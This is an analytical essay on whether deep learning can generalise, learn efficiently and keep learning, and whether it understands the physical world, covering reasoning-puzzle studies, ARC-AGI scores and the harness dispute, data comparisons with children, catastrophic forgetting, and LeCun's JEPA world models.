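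*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written mostly by Claude Opus, replied that the experiment had mistaken limits on output length for limits on reasoning. At ten tokens per move, a Tower of Hanoi solution exceeds 64,000 tokens at 12 or 13 disks, and the experiment used more. One model's output included a statement that it was stopping to avoid making the answer too long. River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, so models received zeros on puzzles that can't be solved. Lawsen then asked several models to write a short program that solves the 15-disk puzzle. He reported very high accuracy but said he had run too few trials for a firm result.

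Lawsen was right that some of the River Crossing puzzles were unsolvable. Shojaee and colleagues cut them from a revised version of their paper, along with Hanoi puzzles of more than 12 disks. The output limit explains much less of the models' failure. Ten disks need only about 10,000 tokens, and Lawsen accepts that the models failed well before the limit. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255. Lawsen also asked models to write a program that solves Hanoi, but this doesn't settle the matter either. The standard program is a textbook exercise, so a model could retrieve it even if deep learning's critics are otherwise right.

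Another possible explanation is that small mistakes add up. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested models on ten disks labelled in a random order, to rule out memorised solutions, and asked for only the first part of the move list. Accuracy fell as the list got longer, in a pattern consistent with small random errors accumulating without any breakdown in reasoning. But the error rate must rise with the number of disks. At one mistake every 40 moves, a model would complete the 31 moves of the five-disk puzzle less than half the time, and Claude solved that puzzle almost every time.

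The effect persists in newer models. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) extended the experiment to nine puzzles and to models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and again reports a sharp collapse in performance as solutions get longer. However, people can design systems that avoid this collapse. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) presents an LLM-based system that completed a Hanoi puzzle of more than a million moves without a mistake. Because Hanoi has a well-known solution, it mostly tests accuracy over a long stretch of familiar work, whereas testing the interpolation argument requires new problems.

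### How ARC tries to supply new problems

Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to test whether a system can solve problems unlike those it was trained on. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and in every pair the same hidden rule turns one grid into the other. The rule might be to fill every closed outline with red and leave the open ones alone. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, which may have more shapes or larger ones. This requires only basic ideas, such as objects, symmetry and the difference between inside and outside. Remembering old answers doesn't help, because each puzzle has its own rule.

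| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 2019 | March 2025 | March 2026 |
| Task | Infer a rule from a few pairs of grids | The same, but with several steps or interacting rules | Work out and win an unfamiliar game |
| Typical time for a person | 30 seconds | 5 minutes | A few minutes, up to about 20 |
| What earns points | Correct grids | Correct grids | Completed levels, with few actions |

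For years, deep learning did badly on the original version, ARC-AGI-1. The winner of a 2020 contest scored about 20% using a brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. Deep learning's first strong contest result came in 2024, when an entry reached 53.5% with test-time training, which adjusts the network's weights on the examples in the puzzle at hand. That method already departs from the fixed database Chollet describes. ARC Prize's paper introducing the third version, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), attributes most later progress to reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI's o1 and o3, and reports that LLMs without such reasoning still do poorly on ARC-AGI-1.

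Scores on ARC-AGI-2 then rose quickly. OpenAI's o3 got 3.0% in May 2025, the best contest entry that year got 24%, and OpenAI reports 95.0% for GPT-6 Astra. Practice may explain part of the rise. Because software can check ARC answers, a developer can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, solve them, and train on the solutions that pass. ARC Prize believes that something like this has happened, by accident or on purpose. Its evidence is that Gemini 3 Deep Think, given a puzzle as plain numbers, correctly matched 3 with green and 6 with magenta in its working, although ARC Prize had not told it the colour code or the name of the test. A high score that came from practice on many similar puzzles would be interpolation, which critics have always agreed that networks can do.

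*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the third version as the first major change of format since 2019. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid, takes an action and sees what changes. Nobody explains what the controls do or what counts as winning. Later levels combine mechanics from earlier ones into harder puzzles, as *Schema* (2026) explains, so the games also test compositional generalisation. ARC Prize made its private games different from the 25 it published, so that practising on the published ones would help less.

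### How version 3 counts efficiency

*VISTA* (2026) sets out the official formula. If a is the number of actions the AI took on a level and h is roughly the median number among people who completed it, the score for the level is

S = min(1.15, (h ÷ a)²)

If h is 10, an AI that takes 20 actions gets 25% for the level and one that takes 100 gets 1%, though in practice ARC Prize stops a run at five times the human count. Later levels carry more weight. In a five-level game, the last level counts five times as much as the first, and a system that completes only three levels can't score above 40% for the game.

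*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that squaring heavily penalizes exploration, while computation inside the model isn't penalized at all. A system can therefore compute for an hour before every move without losing points. ARC Prize admits that reducing time, computing power and risk to a count of actions was an opinionated choice.

ARC Prize says humans can solve 100% of the games because it gave each game to ten members of the public and kept only the games that at least two people finished. An ordinary person would score well below 100%, and OpenAI later estimated that human testers averaged 48% on the public games.

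### The harness dispute

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best score was 0.50%, by Anthropic's Opus 4.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 7.8%, which surprised OpenAI because the model had finished commercial video games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to the harness, the software that connects the model to the games. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again from its past moves and a few brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised older material instead of dropping it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

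ARC Prize had a good reason to keep its setup bare. A harness built by researchers at Duke raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. A gain like the first mostly reflects the ingenuity of the people who wrote the harness. OpenAI's settings, however, are not specific to these games, and the company uses the same ones in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming agent.

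In September ARC Prize decided to report results both ways. Its Standard harness carries forward only the notes that a model chooses to keep, and its Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own features for managing context. These are some of Astra's scores on the semi-private games, which ARC Prize keeps for testing companies' models:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
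| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, used Astra's 99.9% score. Many reports, including one in The Next Web, compared it with Sol's 7.8%, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. The Next Web corrected its report in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The gain from 7.8% to 62.7% on the same harness is still very large for models released within months of each other.

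The Standard harness is better for comparing companies' models because it treats them all alike. The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, because the human testers could also remember their reasoning from one move to the next. But the saved reasoning is hidden, so outsiders can't see what the system carries between moves.

ARC Prize has two reasons for not calling either result AGI. It said at launch that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI had been reached, and the games are small and closed. Each has a definite goal, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, which is rarely true in ordinary life. Astra's 62.7% run also cost far more than human testing, at about $26,000 for 55 games, or roughly $475 a game, compared with about $13 for a human tester.

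### Do the gains refute the argument?

Astra's results on ARC Prize's games refute the strongest form of the claim that deep learning can't solve problems unlike those it was trained on. Chollet's textbook describes an LLM as "helpless" when a problem has no direct equivalent in its training data, and claims that scaling has brought no progress on this. With the Provider Adapter, Astra won games that ARC Prize had kept private, and it used 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline. Before launch, ARC Prize expected people to keep playing more efficiently than AI even once AI could finish the games. It now reports that once a frontier model has grasped the mechanics, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person.

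Critics can answer that developers changed the method. The interpolation argument was about networks that learn from examples and then map an input to an output in a single pass. Reasoning models differ because they are trained with reinforcement learning and write out their working at length. Even Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that giving LLMs room for intermediate steps can ease their limitations.

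Astra's notes fit this reply well. During play it recorded each game's rules in its own shorthand, with entries such as "retract10 to2". When ARC Prize let it run code, it wrote a maze solver for one game, added rules for combat and moving guards, and wrote a program to check its predictions against the screen. That looks a lot like writing a new program on the spot, which Chollet said these models couldn't do on their own. The notes are also symbolic, as Marcus would want.

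The reply saves the old argument, but only by giving up most of what people used it for. The argument applied to RL from the start, since Marcus's Breakout example was an RL system. Astra is still a large neural network whose weights came from training, and in the Standard harness ARC Prize gave it no tools, although nobody outside OpenAI can tell what runs behind the company's interface. Astra also shouldn't score 96.7% with its reasoning effort set to none, as the bottom row of the table shows, if long deliberation mainly explained its performance. It could presumably still write notes at that setting, but much of the skill seems to be in the weights.

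That leaves the possibility that training now covers far more. ARC Prize argued in the spring that models still depended on what they had been trained on, but that they were now trained on chains of reasoning instead of answers. It expected them to do well where they had broad knowledge and where their work could be checked exactly during training. Games with clear wins fit that description, and a developer could have generated any number of practice games similar to the public ones. OpenAI's training data isn't public, so outsiders can't rule this out.

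Even if Astra was interpolating between methods it had practised, it still won unfamiliar games with recombined mechanics in fewer moves than people needed. Being limited to such interpolation is much less serious than the limitation Marcus and Chollet described. They can still defend the narrower claim that models generalise poorly where training provides neither broad knowledge nor a reliable way to check the work, which a game with fixed rules can't test.

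## Can AI learn as quickly as people, and keep learning?

GPT-6 Astra won ARC Prize's games in fewer moves than people needed, but only after OpenAI's largest training run. Critics think this is typical of deep learning, which has poor sample efficiency, meaning that it needs far more data than a person to reach the same level of skill. They also complain that a model stops learning when its developer releases it, because its weights no longer change. They want continual learning, in which a model makes lasting improvements from experience after release without losing earlier skills. A system could have either ability without the other. It might learn a new task in an hour but forget it by the next day, or keep learning indefinitely but need a million examples of each task.

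### How much data does a child get?

LeCun often compares the training data of LLMs with what a small child sees. A child is awake for about 16,000 hours in the first four years. If the eyes send the brain about 2 megabytes a second, the total is

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million bytes ≈ 1.15 × 10^14 bytes

LeCun told a summit in India in 2026 that public internet text also comes to about 10^14 bytes, according to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*. He told a Paris conference that a person would need about 400,000 years to read it all, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*.

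In an earlier version of this comparison, the child received about 50 times as much data as an LLM. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a Harvard lecture, assumed that 2 million optic nerve fibres each carry 10 bytes a second, or 20 megabytes a second in total. That gave the child 1.1 × 10^15 bytes, compared with 2 × 10^13 bytes in the LLM's training text. The newer totals imply a tenth of that rate for the eyes and include five times as much text, which together eliminate the child's lead.

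LeCun compares the bytes a child takes in with the bytes an LLM is trained on to argue that text leaves out most of what people know about the physical world. But the comparison also weakens the case that people are more sample-efficient, because a child who has taken in as many bytes as an LLM hasn't learned from less data. *On the efficiency of human intelligence* (2023) questions the popular claim that a three-year-old learns from a tiny dataset, and uses Meta's Llama 65B, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, as its example of an LLM. At two bytes per token, a child's eyes, which take in 2 megabytes a second, would receive as much data in about 390 hours, or five weeks of waking life.

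But raw bytes are a poor measure of useful information. A child who stares at the ceiling for an hour receives 7 gigabytes by this count but learns almost nothing. What we see hardly changes from one moment to the next, while people write most text to tell somebody something. LeCun accepts that video is redundant but thinks it still contains a great deal about how the world works. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, raises a harder objection in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, which is that people born blind miss nearly all of these bytes yet have the same general intelligence as everyone else.

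People look far more efficient when only language is counted. *AI Learning Efficiency* supposes that a child hears 100 words a minute for 12 hours a day, which comes to 105 million words by age four, a figure its author considers absurdly high. Patel estimates that a person takes in 200 million tokens between birth and adulthood, compared with tens to hundreds of trillions for a leading model. He accepts that including the other senses could raise the person's total to tens or hundreds of billions. The last two rows of this table use round numbers from his ranges.

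| What is counted | Person | LLM | Who had more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bytes by age four, 2024 figures | 1.1 × 10^15 | 2 × 10^13 | Child, by about 50 times |
| Bytes by age four, 2026 figures | About 10^14 | About 10^14 | Neither |
| Language tokens by adulthood | 200 million | 100 trillion | LLM, by 500,000 times |
| Language and senses by adulthood, in tokens | 100 billion | 100 trillion | LLM, by 1,000 times |

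These answers differ so much that no single ratio is very useful. Counting only language probably comes closest to what critics have in mind, since blind people do so well without visual data, but even they have touch, hearing and years of acting in the world.

### The teenage driver

LeCun's other favourite example is driving. In a talk that Columbia Engineering covered, he said that any 17-year-old can learn to drive with 20 hours of practice, but no car can yet drive itself everywhere.

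The teenager already knows a great deal before the 20 hours begin. By 16 she has been awake for about 90,000 hours and has learned how objects move and what pedestrians tend to do. She was also born with a brain that evolution had shaped for seeing and moving. A network that starts from random weights has to learn all of this from its training data.

Patel concludes that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data as the teenager, even counting her 16 years of life. Mileage figures fit that estimate better for Tesla than for Waymo. Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles on their own, which at 25 miles an hour is 8 million hours, or about 90 times the teenager's waking life. Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its supervised self-driving system, which at the same speed is more than 4,000 times her waking life. The true ratio is unknown,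 because neither total is the amount of data the company actually trained on, and Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles.

The comparison is unfair to the companies in other ways too. Their networks must run on a computer inside the car, which rules out the largest models, and smaller networks generally need more data to reach the same performance. The companies also need a car that drives much more safely than a teenager who has just passed her test.

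A fairer comparison would give a general-purpose learning system the equivalent of 16 years of video, games and books, then 20 hours in a car. Nobody has shown that such a system can learn to drive well. One that could would cost far less than collecting billions of miles of driving data, so the companies have a strong reason to try. Past experience explains much of the teenager's advantage, but engineers don't yet know how to give a machine experience that it can put to use so quickly.

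### Is it evolution, or a better way of learning?

In a 2018 experiment, Rachit Dubey and colleagues used a simple platform game to measure how much people rely on what they already know. They changed the game's appearance so that ladders, monsters and other objects no longer looked like anything familiar. People finished the original in under 2 minutes but needed more than 20 once the main visual clues were gone. On a smaller, related game, most such changes made little difference to a reinforcement learning program, because it had never used those clues.

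Deep learning systems can also learn quickly in small environments such as video games. EfficientZero V2, a 2024 system, learned a set of Atari games from about two hours of play each and beat the human baseline on the median game. It learned to predict how each game would respond and practised on those predictions, so it did much more computing for each hour of play. It still struggled with games that require long exploration before any reward.

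Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company SSI, doesn't think prior knowledge fully explains why people learn better than AI models. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He grants that evolution may explain why people are so good at seeing and moving. But our ancestors didn't do mathematics or write programs, and people still learn both reliably, which suggests to him that people have a better learning algorithm. This argument isn't conclusive, because mathematics may draw on much older abilities, such as language and a sense of space. Sutskever offered no measurements, and said circumstances made it hard to discuss in detail the principle he thinks is missing.

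Patel adds that the human genome is too small to contain a trained network. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, while a leading model takes up terabytes. The genome is actually closer to 0.75 gigabytes, since each of its 3 billion letters carries two bits, and this smaller size strengthens his argument. Evolution could still have supplied the goals and settings that make learning in a single lifetime so fast.

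Some researchers hope that size will close the gap, because larger networks learn more from each example and the brain has far more connections than any LLM has weights. Patel's answer uses a scaling law from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study. For a model with N weights trained on D tokens, the prediction error is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that no model could remove, and the other two terms are the errors caused by limited size and limited data. The computing power needed for training is roughly proportional to N × D. For a fixed amount of it, the error is lowest when αA/N^α = βB/D^β, which makes the size term β/α times as large as the data term. An infinitely large network would have no size term, so its data term could be 1 + β/α times as large for the same total error. It would therefore need less data by a factor of

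(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With the study's values of α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the factor is about 8.5, which Patel rounds to 10. That is far smaller than a gap of thousands or more. But the law only describes how well one kind of network predicts text, so it doesn't rule out a better algorithm. It also doesn't measure how fast a large model learns a new task after pretraining, which is closer to what people mean by a quick learner.

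Evolution is a less convincing explanation for how slowly models learn after pretraining. By then a model has a vast amount of background knowledge, but developers still hire hundreds of experts to produce examples for each skill. Patel points to job advertisements for specialists who turn old documents into polished Word files. During RL a model may attempt the same task hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a student would practise it once or twice. However, developers want dependable results across millions of users, so they may use more examples and practice than a model needs to learn the task.

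### An employee who can't learn on the job

Patel's complaint about continual learning comes from his own work. In a June essay for his Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he wrote that he had spent over a hundred hours trying to get LLMs to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help with essays, and he rated them five out of ten. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things and thinking about what the audience liked. He had no way to give a model lasting feedback, so he kept paying a person for work the model could technically do.

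He compared it to teaching the saxophone by letting each student make one attempt. When a student makes a mistake, the teacher sends her away and writes instructions for the next student, who has never touched a saxophone. Nobody learns to play this way, however good the instructions become.

Patel concluded from this that if AI progress stopped there, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. Trenton Bricken of Anthropic had told him that even if progress stalled, companies could collect data on each white-collar task and automate those jobs within five years.

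Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed in a reply to the essay that learning on the job is very useful. But he thought that ordinary extra training with a little RL would probably solve Patel's podcast problems, and that nobody had yet made this easy for customers. He also argued that something other than an inability to learn on the job held models back at most tasks. At programming, the agents of mid-2025 couldn't match a person given three hours, usually because they got confused or managed the work badly. He thinks people learn at work by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, much as RL does. In his view, models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each correction, but he expects both to improve.

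*Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) sharpens the argument by pointing out that companies were paying to train models on web browsers and Excel. If models will soon learn on the job, Patel argued, this training is pointless, and if they won't, AGI isn't close. The first claim doesn't follow, because training a model on Excel once gives the skill to every copy, which could be worth paying for even if each copy could have learned it at work. By 2026 Patel himself was writing that companies could be "ludicrously inefficient" in training and still make money, because they spread the cost over billions of sessions. His argument therefore applies best to jobs that depend on local knowledge or that change faster than a developer can retrain the model.

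### Why developers don't just keep training

A model can keep learning after release if its developer continues to adjust its weights, but new training can destroy old skills. Suppose a tiny network has two weights, a and b, and outputs ax + by for the input (x, y). Training has set both weights to 1, so it correctly outputs 2 for (1, 1). Its developer now wants an output of 3 for (1, 0). Only a affects that output, so training raises a to 3 and leaves b at 1. The network now outputs 4 for (1, 1) instead of 2. Setting a to 3 and b to −1 would have handled both cases, but training on the new case alone doesn't change b.

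In an LLM, the same weights contribute to many abilities, so training on one firm's accounts could damage the model's French. Researchers call this problem catastrophic forgetting. The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989, after a small network that had learned one set of sums lost them while learning another.

Developers can reduce this forgetting by mixing old examples with the new ones, and training the tiny network on both cases together does lead to 3 and −1. Other methods restrict changes to weights that matter for old tasks, or store what is new in a small set of extra weights. But replaying old examples takes computing power, and a model with fewer weights free to change has less capacity to learn.

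Releasing a model that keeps changing also creates practical problems. If a developer updates shared weights with one customer's files, the model may reveal those files to another customer. Keeping a separate copy of the weights for each customer avoids this but costs more. Every update changes the system that safety testers approved, so someone has to decide when to test it again.

Companies already get round some of this by releasing new versions. A co-writer of AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, replied to Patel's June essay that companies might shorten the cycle, retraining first every week and later every day on data from real work. That would be clumsy, but to customers it might look almost the same as an employee improving overnight.

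### What notes and long contexts can replace

An AI can handle rules like the accountant's April rule by saving notes and retrieving them later, without any change to its weights. Notes have an advantage over weights here because the accountant can read the note and delete it if the rule changes.

Notes fail when they omit something important. Patel found that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, often undid an improvement they had worked out together because its summary of the session left out the reason for it. A better summary would prevent this, but no one could learn the saxophone from a summary. Much office work can be taught only partly through notes. For example, an editor can write down that the host dislikes long introductions, but probably not everything she uses to judge that a joke has gone on too long.

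A model could also keep the whole record in its context instead of summarising it. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, say this isn't practical over weeks or months. Length alone may be less of an obstacle than they suggest. At Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour, a person hears and reads about 320,000 words in a working month, or roughly 430,000 tokens, and several current models accept a million tokens. But a year's worth wouldn't fit, and an agent's own working and tool results fill the context much faster. The model also has to find the right sentence in the record and use it.

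GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games nearly tripled once OpenAI let it keep its earlier reasoning. That result, which is part of the ARC-AGI-3 harness dispute, gives some idea of what better memory can do without changing a model's weights. But people finish these games in minutes, and the score doesn't measure whether playing one game makes a model better at the next. External memory has clearly narrowed the gap with people within a single task, but the claim that it can replace six months of experience in a job still needs evidence.

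Defenders of current models reply that in-context learning may be enough if it improves sufficiently. Patel saw this kind of learning work when he rewrote a bad paragraph and showed the model his version. Its suggestions for the next paragraph improved, but the improvement disappeared when the session ended. Khoja and Hiscott quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying in August 2025 that developers might train a model specifically to learn over its context, and perhaps also update its weights during the conversation. Greenblatt also finds it very plausible that continual learning will grow out of in-context learning.

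This reply is convincing for facts, preferences and recorded decisions, where fixed weights are already only a modest handicap. The reply is much weaker for skills people learn through practice. GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage on the Hendrycks test, but Khoja, who helped write the test, and Hiscott think one advance as large as the first reasoning models may be enough to fix this. According to an extract from the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel expected companies to release something they would call continual learning in 2026, but thought reaching the human level might take another five to ten years.

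### Learning from experience

David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton proposed a bigger change in their 2025 essay "Welcome to the Era of Experience". They argue that useful human data is running out in fields such as mathematics and programming, and that imitating people can't take a system far beyond what people know. They want agents to learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions, over months or years instead of in short conversations. The rewards would come from the world rather than from a person's opinion of an answer. For example, a fitness agent could learn from its user's heart rate and sleep, while the user chose the goal and corrected the agent if those measurements didn't reflect it.

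One of Silver and Sutton's examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started with human proofs and then generated far more of its own, with software checking each one. Reinforcement learning on programming tasks works similarly, but it normally ends before customers get the model. Silver and Sutton want agents to keep learning for as long as they are in use.

Experience comes slowly outside fields like these. Software can check a huge number of proofs overnight, but a company closes its annual accounts once a year, so a system that needed hundreds of attempts would take centuries to learn the task. The proposal therefore needs much better sample efficiency, or simulations realistic enough to practise in. The same is true of the eager "superintelligent 15-year-old" that Sutskever imagines learning to be a programmer or a doctor after deployment.

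AI systems have one advantage over human trainees because many copies can work at once and combine what they learn. Patel thinks a model that learned on the job in this way could quickly become superintelligent in effect, even without better algorithms. A thousand copies closing the books of a thousand firms would get their hundreds of attempts in a single year, provided the firms let them share what they learned.

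## Can AI trained mostly on text understand the physical world?

An agent that learns from the consequences of its actions also needs to predict them, so that it can reject a bad action without trying it. Someone reaching for a full cup at the edge of a table can predict that a careless push will tip it over, and so reaches more slowly. Researchers call whatever makes such predictions possible a world model. According to The Indian Express' *‘Godfather of AI’ Yann LeCun calls AGI overrated*, LeCun told audiences in early 2026 that LLMs can't plan because they don't have a world model, and that this makes the industry's rush towards agents a recipe for disaster.

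He blames the training data first. He estimates that all the public text on the internet takes up about as much space as half an hour of uploads to YouTube, Hindustan Times reported. People also rarely write down obvious facts, such as that a cup stays put when you let go of it on a flat table. But developers now train the leading models on images, sound and video as well, so this criticism applies to less of the field than it once did.

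LeCun's other objection also applies to those models. An LLM assigns a probability to every possible next token, which works because the vocabulary is finite. A video frame could be followed by far too many different frames to list, and most of the differences between them, such as the position of each leaf on a tree, don't matter. A white ball on a black floor might be equally likely to roll left or right. A network that must output a single next frame, and is penalized for the squared error in each pixel, does best by drawing a grey ball in both places. LeCun concludes that generative methods, which try to produce the data itself, "should be abandoned for real-world understanding".

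Modern video generators mostly avoid the grey balls because they produce one possible future at a time instead of an average, but they are slow. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) cites a comparison in which a robot took about 4 minutes to plan each action by generating video and about 16 seconds with LeCun's method. The speed difference is a good reason to prefer his method for robots, but it doesn't show that a video generator understands less.

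### How a JEPA predicts

LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts a summary of the missing part of a scene instead of its pixels. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained one on more than a million hours of internet video. LeCun was among them. Training repeats these steps:

1. The training program cuts a clip into small patches and hides some of them.
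2. A neural network called the encoder turns the visible patches into lists of numbers, called embeddings.
3. A second network, the predictor, takes those embeddings and the positions of the hidden patches, and outputs a guess at the embedding of each hidden patch.
4. A slowly changing copy of the encoder processes the whole clip and supplies the target embeddings.
5. The program adjusts the encoder and the predictor to make the guesses closer to the targets.

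If x is the visible part of the clip, y the whole clip and Δ the hidden positions, the program minimises

error = | P(E(x), Δ) − Ē(y) |

where E is the encoder, P the predictor and Ē the slow copy. No step rebuilds the picture. The encoder can therefore lower the error by leaving out what the predictor can't guess, such as the leaves, and keeping what it can, such as the path of a thrown ball.

The program could also reduce the error to zero by giving every clip the same embedding, but the embeddings would then be useless. The slow copy helps prevent this because the program never adjusts it directly to reduce the error. *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) describes a newer version that replaces the copy with a penalty for embeddings that are too alike.

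One weakness of the design is that unpredictable details can be important. Whether a child at the kerb will run into the road is hard to predict and matters more than anything else in the scene. A predictor that outputs one embedding also has to blend possible futures, as the network that drew grey balls did. Researchers have proposed a JEPA that predicts a range of futures, but according to *From Generation to Simulation* they have studied it only in theory and on toy problems.

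Watching video doesn't reveal which command to a robot's motors produces which movement, as *Physical AI* (2026) points out. Assran and colleagues therefore froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot-arm recordings, so that it could take the current embedding and a movement and predict the next embedding. To give the robot a task, someone supplies a photograph of the result they want. A planning program then searches for the sequence of H movements whose predicted result is closest to the photograph:

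a* = the sequence a₁, …, a_H that minimises | ẑ(a₁, …, a_H) − z_goal |

Here ẑ is the predicted final embedding and z_goal is the embedding of the photograph. The search starts with random sequences, keeps the best ones, tries variations on them and repeats. The robot then moves, takes a new picture and plans again.

### What the latest JEPA can do

In the most recent large test, published on 8 October 2026, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (*RoboJEPA*, 2026) trained predictors of up to 8 billion weights, the largest JEPA predictors so far, on 15,000 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot. They then gave a real robot arm three tasks without training it specially for any of them. For context, they also tested π0.5, a vision-language-action model, which is trained first on text and images and then to output robot movements.

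| Success rate on a real arm | RoboJEPA, 8 billion weights | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp an object | 67% | 5% |
| Lift it | 50% | 0% |
| Pick it up and place it elsewhere | 27% | 53% |

Zholus and colleagues warn against treating this as a contest, because RoboJEPA received a photograph of the finished state, taken with the same robot, while π0.5 received a written instruction. They also suspect that π0.5 failed at lifting because the word "lift" is rare in its robot data. Still, π0.5, which is derived from a language model, did the hardest task about twice as often as RoboJEPA. That is some evidence against LeCun's claim that the architecture of LLMs doesn't apply to the real world.

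LeCun's architecture improves with size much as LLMs do, so the results don't support an argument against scaling either. In simulation, models learned to move the arm to a chosen position after about 10^20 arithmetic operations of training, to get round an obstacle after about 10^21, and to push an object roughly the right way after about 10^22. On the real arm, models with fewer than 2 billion weights often opened the gripper by accident and dropped the object. But the architecture's prediction error is close to the floor that Zholus and colleagues estimate for their current data and training, and the largest model needs several seconds to plan, which is too slow for catching a ball.

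LeCun had no part in this work, because he left Meta in late 2025 and started AMI Labs in Paris. The company announced a first funding round of $1.03 billion on 10 March 2026, at a valuation of about $4.5 billion, according to Sacra's *AMI Labs*. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reported that preprints from researchers close to him in late May gave a proof supporting the JEPA training target, but also showed that current models are brittle. By September, TechCrunch was running the headline "World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets", which ClawBeat (2026) repeats. The best public evidence for LeCun's approach therefore comes from Meta.

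Investors also use "world model" for other products. Fortune (2026) describes Overworld, a start-up that builds video game scenes that change as a character moves through them. World Labs, which also generates 3D scenes, agreed on 28 September to join the chipmaker AMD (World Labs, 2026). These companies generate the scene itself, the approach LeCun wants to abandon, so investment in "world models" doesn't necessarily mean that investors agree with him.

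### Do small errors add up?

In lectures, LeCun also used to argue that LLMs were doomed by the same arithmetic that makes long tasks risky for an unchecked agent. If each token has an independent chance e of an error that can't be undone, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

With e = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. At 10,000 tokens, an ordinary length for a reasoning model's working, it is less than 0.01%.

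The formula is right, but its assumptions don't fit a model that can check its work. Suppose that once the working has gone wrong, each further token has a chance r of putting it right, because the model writes something like "that can't be right" and goes back. The chance that the working is on track after n tokens is then

P_n = r/(r + e) + [e/(r + e)] × (1 − r − e)^n

When r = 0, this is LeCun's formula. For any larger r, the chance settles at r/(r + e) instead of falling towards zero.

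| Tokens | No recovery | r = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 94% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 91% |
| 10,000 | Under 0.01% | 91% |

An r of 0.01 is quite modest, since it means that a mistake typically survives for a hundred tokens before the model corrects it.

The assumption that errors are independent is also doubtful. If a model misreads one question in ten, and makes ten errors in each of those answers and none in the rest, it averages one error per 1,000-token answer, as in LeCun's example, but 90% of its answers are right. The LLM-based system that finished a million-move Hanoi puzzle without a mistake was already evidence against the original argument.

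A JEPA can have the same problem as a text model. When it plans several steps ahead, it feeds its own predictions back in as inputs, so its errors can grow. Zholus and colleagues first trained their models to predict only two steps from their own outputs, and on the obstacle task a model with 300 million weights did better than one with a billion. When they increased this to ten steps, larger models did better fairly consistently.

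LeCun's formula remains a good guide where mistakes can't be undone, such as when a robot drops a glass or an office agent sends the wrong email. By contrast, a model doing algebra can go back and correct a bad line.

### What is inside a network that only predicts?

Finding out whether prediction alone produces a world model partly requires looking inside a network, and this is easier when the world is small enough for researchers to know all of it. *Emergent World Representations* used the board game Othello, in which players take turns placing discs on an 8 by 8 board and flipping their opponent's. The network, Othello-GPT, was trained only on lists of moves, without the board or the rules, but it learned to output legal moves.

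*Emergent World Representations* (2022) tested whether Othello-GPT, a network trained to predict moves in the board game Othello, represents the board internally. The researchers trained a probe, a small separate network, to predict what is on each square from Othello-GPT's internal activity, and it did so with high accuracy. Because a probe can find information that the network never uses, they also edited the internal activity to match a slightly different board. Othello-GPT's predicted moves changed to suit the new board. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) later showed that a much simpler probe works if it labels pieces as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white.

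Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, set a harder test, which was whether a network would apply the rules of its world to a new task. Kepler could predict where a planet would be by fitting an ellipse. Newton's law of gravity gives the same ellipses but also covers problems Kepler's method can't, because it gives the force:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

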